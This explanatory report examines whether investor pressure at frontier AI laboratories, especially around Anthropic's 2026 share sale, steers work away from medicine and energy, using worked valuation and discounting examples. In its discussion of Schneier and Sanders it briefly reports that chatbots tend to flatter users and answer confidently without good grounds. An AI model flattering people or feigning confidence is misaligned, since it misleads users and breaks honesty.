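# Commercial incentives and societal needs in frontier AI development

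## The argument and its terms

Frontier laboratories are companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three started out aiming to advance science or benefit humanity. Today they sell chatbots, programming tools and assistants for office work, and investors value such businesses very highly. Anthropic began trading in November 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

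Critics argue that prices like that pull the work off course. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and a laboratory that must justify its price will spend both on whatever customers buy, even where work on disease or clean energy would do more good. People usually make this complaint in a single sentence, which makes it hard to check. Taken apart, it has four steps:

1. Frontier development costs more than gifts or early sales can cover, so a laboratory needs large outside capital.
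2. Investors want that capital back with a profit, and the money has to come from paying customers.
3. What customers pay for differs from what society most needs.
4. So computing power and researchers go to the wrong work.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The need for capital would disappear if frontier models became cheap to build, or if a government or a rich parent company paid without asking for a return. The pressure to sell would ease if investors were content to wait decades. Every industry has some gap between sales and social benefit, so critics have to show that the gap in AI is large. The conclusion also needs a premise that critics often leave unstated, that the chips and people now used for commercial products would otherwise have gone to medicine or energy. This premise may be false, since researchers who stop working on chatbots may go to hedge funds instead.

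### Five terms

Social value is the total benefit of a piece of work to everyone it affects, minus the harm, regardless of who pays for it. The social value of a new street lamp, for example, includes the benefit to the household that asked for it and to every passer-by, minus the harm to the neighbour who loses some sleep because it lights their bedroom.

The captured share is the fraction of social value that the developer receives as revenue. A plumber who charges $200 to stop a leak that would have done $10,000 of damage captures 2 per cent.

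Commercial incentives can distort the choice of projects when the share of social value that a developer captures varies between projects, but not merely because that share is low. If every project returned the same 2 per cent, revenue would rank projects in the same order as social value, and a profit-seeking laboratory choosing among equally costly projects would pick the best one. Suppose instead that one project would be worth $10 billion to society and return 20 per cent of that to its developer, while another, at the same cost, would be worth $50 billion but return only 2 per cent. The developer would earn $2 billion from the first and $1 billion from the second, so it would build the first, and society would forgo $40 billion of additional benefit. These numbers are invented, but critics claim that real choices in AI follow this pattern.

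An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. When a bar sells a drink at midnight, for example, the price does not account for the lost sleep of the people upstairs. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company's share prospectus gives little space to the risks to everyone else, and called for a second document to cover them. The omission is not a serious fault, since a prospectus exists to inform people who buy shares, but it illustrates the term because people outside the sale have no equivalent document.

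A spillover is a benefit that work done for one purpose brings to people or fields that did not pay for that work. For example, when a supermarket clears snow from its car park for shoppers, children at the school next door also get a safe path. Spillovers matter here because a product sold mainly to office workers may also be very useful to biologists.

A model's value to a user depends partly on whether it is general-purpose, meaning that people can apply it to many tasks. The same chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord and explain a recipe. The usual contrast is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system built to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which TIME described as able to model those structures "but not much else". Fortune (2026) reported that over 3 million researchers use it.

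### How the laboratories began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the first of the frontier AI labs, in London in 2010. They hoped to build general AI and apply it to scientific problems. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab could then draw on the profits from Google's search and advertising business.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to encourage its researchers to publish, and to share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) reported that donors had provided $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts that included at least $50 million from each of two cloud providers. The founders had thought that progress would depend more on good ideas than on supercomputers, but they changed their minds as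 larger language models kept improving. In 2019 they estimated that they would have to raise around $10 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

In March 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) still said it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. The plan lasted about a year, and by 2020, according to OpenAI, the company had to show that its technology could bring in revenue well before AGI in order to raise more capital. It then built its first product.

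This is good evidence from inside a laboratory for the first half of the argument. OpenAI published the 2024 account while arguing for a restructuring that would give investors ordinary shares, so it had a reason to present outside capital as necessary. But the 2019 statement does not have that slant, and the product followed it within two years, whatever OpenAI's motive for the later account.

Anthropic followed a similar path, but faster. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and started the company in early 2021 with his sister Daniela and other colleagues. It described itself as an AI safety and research company, and raised $124 million for computationally intensive research and for prototypes of "reliable and steerable" systems (Anthropic, 2021). It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its 2021 papers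 gave that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that offered its shares to the public, that phrase had become "the long-term benefit of humanity".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two years later more than 300 million people used it every week, most of them for free. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in 2023. That same year, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and the combined laboratory went to work on Gemini. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the commercial use of language models at "practically zero" when Anthropic began. They put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of about $100 billion by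 July 2026.

The laboratories clearly changed what they do, and in the direction one would expect if they needed investors. This history does not show that they changed for the worse, since a free assistant for hundreds of millions of people might have very high social value.

### Who makes the argument

The argument's most persistent advocates are Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. In a 2024 essay, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), they compared the AI boom to the California gold rush and warned that outsize profits could warp people's priorities. They make the argument most fully in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). They class models' tendencies to mix up facts, lack context or fall for silly tricks as technological problems, and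 treat who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity and whether publishers lose their revenue to it as questions about market incentives. In the interview *Most AI Problems Are Really Capitalism Problems* (2026), Schneier says that a lot of people's problems with AI are "capitalism problems".

The argument's main illustration is an AI assistant for a doctor. The assistant could free her to spend longer with each patient and explain things properly, or the managers of the practice could give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which outcome occurs.

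The example is persuasive about how employers use a finished tool. The four-step argument's conclusion is about what laboratories choose to build, and the example is much weaker evidence for that. Schneier and Sanders make a more relevant observation when they note that the technology doesn't require companies to retrain models constantly at the largest possible scale, or to run them on every web search. They call these practices a corporate decision made under market incentives. They cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on public computers using licensed data and hydropower, as the work of developers with different incentives.

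The distinction between technological and market problems is also less clear than the titles suggest. Chatbots tend to flatter their users and to answer confidently without good grounds. The essay classes both faults as technological, but gives a market explanation for them, which is that developers choose to train models that please people. It acknowledges that the two kinds of problem influence each other, but separates them because their remedies differ. It considers pauses in research and moratoria on data centres misdirected, and instead favours making companies pay their energy and environmental costs, taxing profits, enforcing antitrust law and widening the duties of corporations beyond their majority shareholders.

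A July 2026 essay, presented in the Berkman Klein Center's *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (2026), expresses the fear that AI companies will capture the value that entire industries create. This would be too large a share, whereas the argument about neglected needs depends on companies capturing too small a share of the value of the most useful work. Both can be true if companies can charge a great deal for replacing office labour and very little for, say, preventing an epidemic, but evidence for one does not support the other.

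Further left, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) treats AI as a way to shift income and power from workers to owners, and rejects even Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership. It argues that investors pay billions to make computers know things because this lowers the price of the knowledge workers have to sell. If so, the mismatch between sales and needs arises because customers buy AI to save on wages.

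Some scientists hold a milder version of the argument. They would have applied AI to research before selling it to consumers. The most prominent is Hassabis, who told an interviewer for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that he had always seen AI as potentially the ultimate tool for advancing knowledge.

The main reply to all these critics is that revenue from ordinary customers pays for general-purpose models that scientists also use. OpenAI makes a similar claim in *Built to benefit everyone*, which says the company's structure ensures that its "mission and commercial success advance together".

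### Two problems that resemble this one

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on anyone else, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

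They illustrate the difference with two imaginary developers. Ted wants a program that screens job applications without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the program still discriminates by using names and addresses that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It works, and he keeps running it even as political polarisation rises sharply. The system does what Mark wanted but harms other people.

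Mark's case is close to the subject here because it involves an externality. But both stories begin after somebody has decided what to build, and the complaint about commercial incentives is about that decision. A chatbot could obey its operator perfectly and harm nobody, yet still use chips that would have done more good in a search for new antibiotics.

This argument is also separate from the claim that competition makes companies careless. OpenAI took that danger seriously in 2019, when it said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. Rivals could race just as recklessly to build a drug-discovery system as to build an office assistant. And a laboratory with no competitors that tested everything carefully would still have to build products for paying customers.

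### What counts as a need

People disagree about what counts as a societal need, including whether a companion for the lonely, a better weapon or a cheaper film meets one. A customer who pays for something gives at least some evidence that it is worth having, but payment is a skewed measure because it gives more weight to the wishes of people with money and leaves out anyone who is not party to the sale. Korinek and Balwit accept that a complete ranking of society's goals is unattainable in practice, so they settle for a partial one, which orders some outcomes and leaves others unranked.

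In this report, a societal need means work with high social value, and the test cases are medicine and energy. Few people would dispute that less disease or cheaper clean power is a gain, so the argument does not depend on a definition of a good society. The two fields are also useful to compare because their commercial incentives differ. Medicine has patents, insurers and patients who pay, so a developer can hope to earn something from a cure. Part of the benefit of clean energy goes to people who don't pay for it, and AI companies are large buyers of electricity.

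The laboratories seem to share the public's view of medicine, at least. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* that they were turning to health care to repair their image, reasoning that new cures would be better publicity than blame for big electric bills. This motive complicates the claim that laboratories respond only to paying customers, because a company under public attack may find goodwill worth paying for even when the work earns little.

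## How a high valuation turns into pressure to sell products

A company's valuation is the worth of the whole business implied by its current share price. For a frontier laboratory, almost all of that valuation rests on profits that investors expect in later years. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and that record alone would not justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion. One can work backwards from the valuation to the future sales needed to justify it.

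### From share price to sales target

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Suppose an investor bought at that price and plans to hold for five years.

1. The investor wants a return of 10 per cent a year. If Anthropic pays no dividends, all of that has to come from a rising share price, and after five years the company must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $2.4 trillion.
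2. Suppose that buyers in five years' time will pay 25 times yearly profit for the shares. Anthropic then needs a yearly profit of about $97 billion.
3. Suppose also that it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, after all costs and tax. It then needs yearly revenue of about $322 billion.
4. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which comes to about $68 billion over a full year. Sales therefore have to grow 4.7-fold, or 37 per cent a year.

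The return, the multiple of 25, the margin and the five years are all assumptions for the sake of the example. So is a fixed number of shares. If Anthropic pays its staff partly in new shares, the whole company has to be worth more before each old share has earned its 10 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
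| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $322 billion | 37% |
| Profit margin of 15%, not 30% | $644 billion | 57% |
| Shares sell for 15 times profit, not 25 | $537 billion | 51% |
| Shares sell for 40 times profit, not 25 | $201 billion | 24% |
| Investor wants 15% a year, not 10% | $402 billion | 43% |
| Investor holds for ten years, not five | $519 billion | 23% |

The margin makes the most difference, and nobody yet knows what it will be. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent for the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That figure excludes staff pay in shares and some charitable charges, so even the 15 per cent row assumes a more profitable business than the present one. Patient investors might ease the pressure by accepting much slower growth, but the last row shows that the company would then have to end up much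 bigger.

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to such calculations altogether. He argues that their inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics, and that the people producing trillion-dollar valuations cannot say what the AI industry will look like in five years. Professional estimates vary widely, which supports his argument. According to Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, the research firm New Constructs calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035, and suggested that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion.

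The share price is also too volatile to guide product plans. On Friday 4 December the shares rose 10.98 per cent to $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). On the assumptions above, that one session added about $35 billion to the yearly revenue Anthropic will need, but its managers presumably did not change their product plans in response.

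The arithmetic shows only the scale of what shareholders are hoping for. From month to month, they watch cruder measures. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, an attempt to value the company, the finance professor Damodaran (2026) recalls his earlier argument that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI on "buzzy metrics" such as the annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If he is right, a sale this quarter matters more to investors than the five-year sum implies, and research that might pay off in 2035 matters less.

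### What Anthropic raised and what it owes

Anthropic (2026) reported that the share sale brought in $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) privately bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Several of them supply the chips or data centres that Anthropic depends on, so part of that money will probably return to them as payment for computing. When Anthropic sells more, these companies gain both as shareholders and as suppliers.

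The company was not short of cash before the sale. Nolan puts its liquidity at the end of September at $146.6 billion, including a credit line. The new money brings the total to about $264 billion before fees.

Anthropic's bills are larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the October prospectus. The amended prospectus of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. A little over a week later, *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh, 2026) put the total at almost $901 billion.

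The amount Anthropic cannot cancel matters more than the total. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70 per cent of their value, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Anthropic has to pay that much whether or not it uses the capacity. Rijo reports that the full set of commitments runs over about two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, $895 billion would be $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic now takes in, but the payments are unlikely to be even. Parekh lists about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's AI chips alone, which would average $32 billion a year.

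The cash would cover about 60 per cent of the non-cancellable contracts in Tully's count. The rest has to come from customers, or from investors who expect customers later. The contracts create firmer pressure than the valuation does, because a disappointed shareholder can sell the shares, but a supplier can go to court to enforce its contract.

### Why the share price matters once the money is in the bank

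An economist might say that Anthropic's valuation is irrelevant to which products it chooses. The company keeps the $91.6 billion even if its shares fall. A programming tool that would earn $5 billion a year would still earn that much if investors valued the company at a tenth of the price, and a drug-discovery system's earnings wouldn't change either. A profit-seeking company would therefore rank its projects in the same order at any valuation.

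This is mostly right, and it weakens the popular complaint that the size of the valuation itself causes the harm. A high valuation adds to the ordinary pressure to make money only if people who influence decisions lose something when it falls.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, though the holdings are surely very uneven. Each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. Other employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on later prices.

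Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure it. He was not discussing how the company allocates chips, but the same reasoning should apply if it uses a large block of them to work on a disease whose sufferers cannot pay.

Future fundraising also adds to the pressure, because a company that expects to need more capital gives up less ownership for each billion dollars when its share price is high. Damodaran notes that Anthropic's computing commitments expose it to a risk of default, with a credit rating of BB+, and that the company would respond by pointing to its access to new capital. That response is more convincing while the shares are doing well.

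Listed companies in the United States also face pressure from having to publish results every three months. "Private investors can back a vision and wait years for results," Nigel Green, the head of a financial advisory firm, said in CNN's *The hard part is about to begin* (2026). CNN gave the example of Broadcom, whose shares fell by more than 13 per cent in a week in June even though it had just reported revenue growth of 48 per cent. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) but fell below the $83 offer price within a week (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026).

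Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines how this pressure might reach a manager. The company has promised customers a launch and reserved the computing capacity for it. The safety team asks for more tests, the sales team wants to release, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma proposes that boards model a 90-day delay before approving any launch, to find out whether the company could afford one. His scenario concerns safety, but a research group that wants the same chips for work with no buyer would face the same financial pressure.

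### What customers pay for

In the worked example, Anthropic has to add about $25 billion of yearly revenue in the first year and about $86 billion in the fifth. Targets of that size favour some products over others. A subscription at $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so adding $25 billion would take more than 100 million new subscribers, or 2,500 new customers paying $10 million a year each. That is also a lot of customers, but by Rijo's count Anthropic already had about 250 above $10 million in September 2026, along with more than 1,900 above $1 million and more than 11,900 above $100,000. A product that might earn $100 million a year from hospitals in poor countries would supply 0.4 per cent of the first year's target, so somebody would have to argue for building it, even though it might be worthwhile.

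Anthropic gets much of its revenue from businesses. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Parekh, a commentator, credits the growth to Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork, which does office tasks. Parekh's judgement doesn't include a dollar figure for each product, but it fits the customer counts. Companies already spend heavily on programmers and office staff, so they can pay for a tool that does part of that work from an existing budget.

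A drug company that buys Claude Code for its laboratory software appears in the accounts as a business customer, just as an advertising agency does. Revenue by type of customer is therefore weak evidence about social value, because it doesn't show what customers do with the tool.

OpenAI has many more users who pay nothing. In March 2026 it said it was taking in $2 billion a month, CNN reported. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT had reached a billion users by May. Even if all the revenue came from ChatGPT, that would be about $2 per user per month.

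Advertising is the usual way to earn money from people who won't subscribe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a last resort in 2024. In January 2026, the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for US users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. Its stated reason was that advertising would let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. It also promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell them users' conversations.

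The stated reason is plausible. Somebody has to pay for the computing behind a free answer, and a free assistant with advertisements may do more good than one that most people can't afford. But advertising serves both access and revenue, so the decision doesn't reveal which OpenAI would choose if they conflicted. Advertising also gives the company an incentive to keep people using the assistant, because advertisers generally pay more when people stay longer or see more advertisements, while a subscriber pays the same for a short visit as for a long one. OpenAI's promises about answers and privacy don't remove that incentive.

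OpenAI did this as a private company. In June 2026 it filed preliminary papers for a listing, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan, according to NPR, and Parekh expected the listing in 2027. While it stays private, OpenAI has no daily share price to defend and no quarterly questions to answer, but the delay does not reduce the growth needed to reward the investors who put in $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. On the same assumptions as before, and starting from $24 billion a year, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 50 per cent a year to give those investors a 10 per cent return.

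Pressure from investors does not always push a laboratory away from what society needs. CNN cited OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video-generation app, as the kind of change that shareholders would question more closely once the company went public. Shareholders and critics may both ask why a laboratory is spending scarce chips on short videos.

### How tight the pressure is

Anthropic has recently grown much faster than the required 37 per cent a year. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which disappointed investors because it had grown by 144 per cent in the previous quarter. Four more quarters like the third would take revenue to an annual rate of about $314 billion, close to the five-year target. Customers who stay with Claude have also been buying far more of it. Rijo puts net revenue retention, which compares what the same group of customers spends now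 with what it spent a year earlier, at about 900 per cent. A company growing this fast can miss a launch date, or give chips to a project that earns nothing, and still please its shareholders.

Anthropic has spent heavily on a purpose other than growth, matching its employees' donations to charity. The programme added $2.0 billion in non-cash charges to its third-quarter costs, equal to about 12 per cent of the quarter's revenue. Without those charges, the operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. Directors who had to maximise profit every quarter would be unlikely to have accepted them just before a share sale.

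But Anthropic itself expects this growth to slow, possibly significantly, as Parekh notes. Mowshowitz attributes the third-quarter slowdown partly to a period when Claude models compared poorly with their rivals. Users disliked several versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's model lines, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Damodaran also cites a shortage of computing capacity and some companies' move to cheaper open-source models. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

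A frontier model keeps its commercial lead for months at best. A drug company with a patent can earn money from one drug for years while its scientists try something else. An AI laboratory that relied on one model for that long would lose customers to better or cheaper ones. Schneier and Sanders are right that constant retraining is a corporate decision, but no single company could easily choose to retrain less often.

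Computing contracts add to the pressure to sell. Short-term capacity is expensive, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of it. The company has therefore been signing long contracts at lower prices. These reduce the cost of each answer Claude gives, but Anthropic can't cut this spending if sales fall, as it could with short-term capacity. Computing cost Anthropic $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. That ratio would rise again if sales fell while the contracts were still running.

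A special share at least protects the founders from shareholders. It gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, so nobody can buy up stock and force them to chase sales. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The founders' votes make that promise credible. They would also let the founders spend much more on medicine or energy than investors would like, provided Anthropic kept selling enough to pay for the computing it has already ordered.

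## Why the most useful work may earn a developer the least

A laboratory that has to add tens of billions of dollars of revenue each year will compare projects mostly by what they earn. Society would compare them by what they are worth to everyone. Both comparisons fit into a short formula:

- A firm ranks projects by aS/(1 + r)ᵗ − C.
- Society ranks them by S/(1 + d)ᵗ − C.

S is a project's social value and a is the share of it that the developer captures, so the developer's revenue is aS. The project costs C today and pays off after t years. The firm's discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which it marks down future money. At 15 per cent, it treats $115 next year as worth $100 today. Society's discount rate is d. Both formulas are simplified to have the whole benefit arrive at once, and S has to be an average over success and failure, since most attempts to find a drug fail.

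### Two projects, ranked twice

Suppose a laboratory can spend the same money on either building a coding tool or searching for new antibiotics. The laboratory discounts future benefits at 15 per cent a year, while society discounts them at 3 per cent. The figures are invented.

| | Coding tool | Antibiotic discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social value (S) | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Captured share (a) | 30% | 2% |
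| Delay (t) | 1 year | 10 years |
| Cost (C) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Net value to the firm | +$1.6 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| Net value to society | +$8.7 billion | +$36 billion |

The antibiotic project would earn the firm 2 per cent of $50 billion, or $1 billion. Discounting that over ten years at 15 per cent divides it by about 4, leaving $0.25 billion against a cost of $1 billion. Society's lower discount rate divides the full $50 billion by only 1.34. The firm therefore builds the coding tool, and society goes without a project worth four times as much to it as the tool.

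The antibiotic project is worth much less to the firm than to society, mainly because the firm captures so little of its value. Before costs, the project is worth $0.25 billion to the firm and $37.2 billion to society, a 150-fold gap. The firm's small share accounts for a factor of 50 and the difference in discount rates for a factor of 3. A firm that used society's discount rate would still lose $0.26 billion on the project, and one that didn't discount at all would only break even. If the firm captured 30 per cent of the value, as it does with the coding tool, it would make $2.7 billion despite the ten-year wait.

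Discounting matters more for slower work. With these two rates, the delay would have to be about 35 years for discounting to create as large a gap as the captured share does here.

The example also depends on the firm capturing 30 per cent of the coding tool's value. If rivals forced prices down until the firm captured only 10 per cent, the tool would lose money too. Critics therefore need reasons to expect the captured share to be low for the most useful work in particular.

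### Knowledge is easy to copy

Richard Nelson gave one reason why useful research may earn little in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow developed it into a general theory in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research produces information, which is expensive to discover and cheap to pass on. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it, so the first sale may destroy the seller's monopoly.

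Even the first sale is difficult, because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose an AI laboratory finds a molecule that might kill resistant bacteria. A drug company has little reason to pay without seeing the structure, but showing it the structure gives the discovery away.

A patent solves part of this problem. The laboratory can show the molecule and sue anyone who uses it without permission. But Arrow thought no patent law could cover everything of value in a discovery. He imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. To collect the full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance and every chemist who tested similar metals because of the result.

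Patents let their owners charge for knowledge that costs almost nothing to share, which excludes people who could have used it. A developer's small share of the value it creates is therefore partly a good thing, because it means that knowledge is spreading.

The problem is worst in basic research, which mainly produces knowledge for other researchers to use. Nelson argued in 1959 that nobody can predict which products will come out of it, and that a company may not be in the right business to sell them. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the example of bacteria that scientists found near hot vents in Yellowstone Park. The bacteria contained the heat-stable enzyme needed for the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories now use this method for purposes ranging from diagnosis to forensics, but no company would have studied the vents in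 the hope of selling diagnostic kits.

In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his old argument but admitted one large mistake, which was assuming that nobody could patent the findings of basic science. An American court had allowed a patent on purified human adrenaline nearly a century before the 2006 paper, reasoning that the pure substance does not occur in nature, and later patents on biological materials followed the same logic. Nelson still opposed such patents because some holders had used them to keep competing researchers out. These patents raise the developer's share of a discovery's value, but they can also reduce its total value.

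AI laboratories can charge for a service more easily than for a discovery. A coding tool runs on the laboratory's own computers, and customers pay each time they use it. If the same model helps to explain how a protein causes a disease, the explanation can spread to every drug company after a single query. This is a reason to expect laboratories to keep a larger share of the value that coding tools create, although competition from rival models limits what any one laboratory can charge.

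Arrow also found a possible bias against major inventions, even where nobody can copy them. If competing factories make a part for $10 and an inventor finds a way to make it for $9, she can charge a $1 royalty and keep the whole gain. If her method cuts the cost to $1, she may earn the most by charging a royalty of, say, $5, because many more people will buy the part at $6. Buyers then keep some of the benefit through the lower price. Arrow offered this conclusion only tentatively, but it gives a reason to expect inventors to capture a smaller share of the benefit as their inventions become more important.

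### Buyers count by wealth

Revenue also depends on what people can afford. A law firm may pay hundreds of dollars to save a partner an hour, while a village clinic can't pay that much for a tool that would prevent several deaths. Economists often measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, and by that measure the hour saved could count for more than the deaths prevented. S therefore has to count the benefit itself, or it will miss this gap between benefit and revenue.

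In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), a lecture on whether markets choose the right direction for technology, the economist Daron Acemoglu describes how seed companies breed crops to resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries. Poor countries have related but different pests, so the new varieties do less for them and their farmers mostly don't adopt them. Acemoglu cites an estimate by Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry that better-targeted innovation could raise the world's agricultural output by about 58 per cent. He also reports that medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

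That 58 per cent comes from a model and may well be too high. Even a tenth of it would be a very large benefit, and the simplest explanation for why seed companies have not captured it is that the farmers who need those seeds have little money.

### Firms wait less patiently

The example's 15 per cent discount rate for the firm is higher than the 10 per cent return wanted by the investor in Anthropic's shares discussed earlier, because a single research project is riskier than a whole company. At 10 per cent, the firm would still lose $0.61 billion on the antibiotic project. The 3 per cent discount rate for society is also a choice. Acemoglu uses an estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide, $185 a tonne, based on a 2 per cent discount rate. At that rate, society would gain $40 billion from the antibiotic project.

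Some of the difference between the two rates reflects real risk, and a public body that ignored risk would waste a lot of money. But risk matters more to a firm than to society, which can spread its losses over many people and projects. Arrow argued that a risky project is worth doing if its expected return exceeds the market rate, however uncertain the outcome. A company can't simply buy insurance against failure, because a researcher who gets paid either way has less reason to succeed. Arrow's partial remedy was a large corporation that runs many small projects and so "acts as its own insurance company".

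This weakens the case that frontier laboratories must be impatient. Anthropic has more than $200 billion in cash and credit, and could run 20 antibiotic-sized projects for less than a tenth of that, so the failures would tend to average out. But spreading the risk would not raise the 2 per cent share, so on these figures Anthropic would just have 20 unprofitable projects.

Patents add to the pressure for speed because their fixed term leaves less time to sell a drug that needs long trials. Evidence from cancer research suggests that companies respond to this pressure.

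AI products also earn money sooner when customers can quickly tell whether they work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. A programmer can run a model's code and decide the same afternoon whether to keep paying. Even if a model quickly predicts that a molecule will cure an infection, testing the prediction may take years.

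### Effects with no price

Someone who takes an effective antibiotic is less likely to infect other people. Those people benefit without paying, so their benefit adds to S but not to the developer's revenue. Harm to outsiders lowers S without reducing revenue, so a bad project can look as profitable as a good one.

Catalini and colleagues describe a harm of this kind in AI. Companies increasingly use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Having people check the agents' work is expensive, so a company may save money by leaving it unchecked. The company keeps the savings, while customers and the public share the risk of hidden errors. The argument is theoretical, and the researchers do not measure the harm. They also leave out some ordinary restraints. For example, a company whose agent ruins a client's accounts may lose the client and face a lawsuit.

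Other unpriced effects are harder to measure in dollars. Korinek's *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists discrimination and the loss of human autonomy among them. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have since argued for steering AI towards work that benefits labour.

### Products that earn more than they are worth

A developer can also receive more than its work adds, by taking sales from a competitor. Suppose a second laboratory spends $1 billion on a slightly better coding tool and wins $3 billion of business from the first. Users gain only $0.5 billion, because they already had a good tool, so the captured share is 600 per cent. The second laboratory makes the same $1.6 billion profit as in the original example, but society loses about $0.5 billion.

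Economists call this business stealing, and the National Research Council describes two related ways to spend too much on research. First, many companies may compete for the same large market, each ignoring how its entry reduces the others' chances. Drug companies, for instance, spend billions pursuing the next blockbuster and little on drugs with smaller sales. Second, companies may race to launch first. Launching a software application six months before a rival can be very valuable to the company, but customers gain only six months' earlier use.

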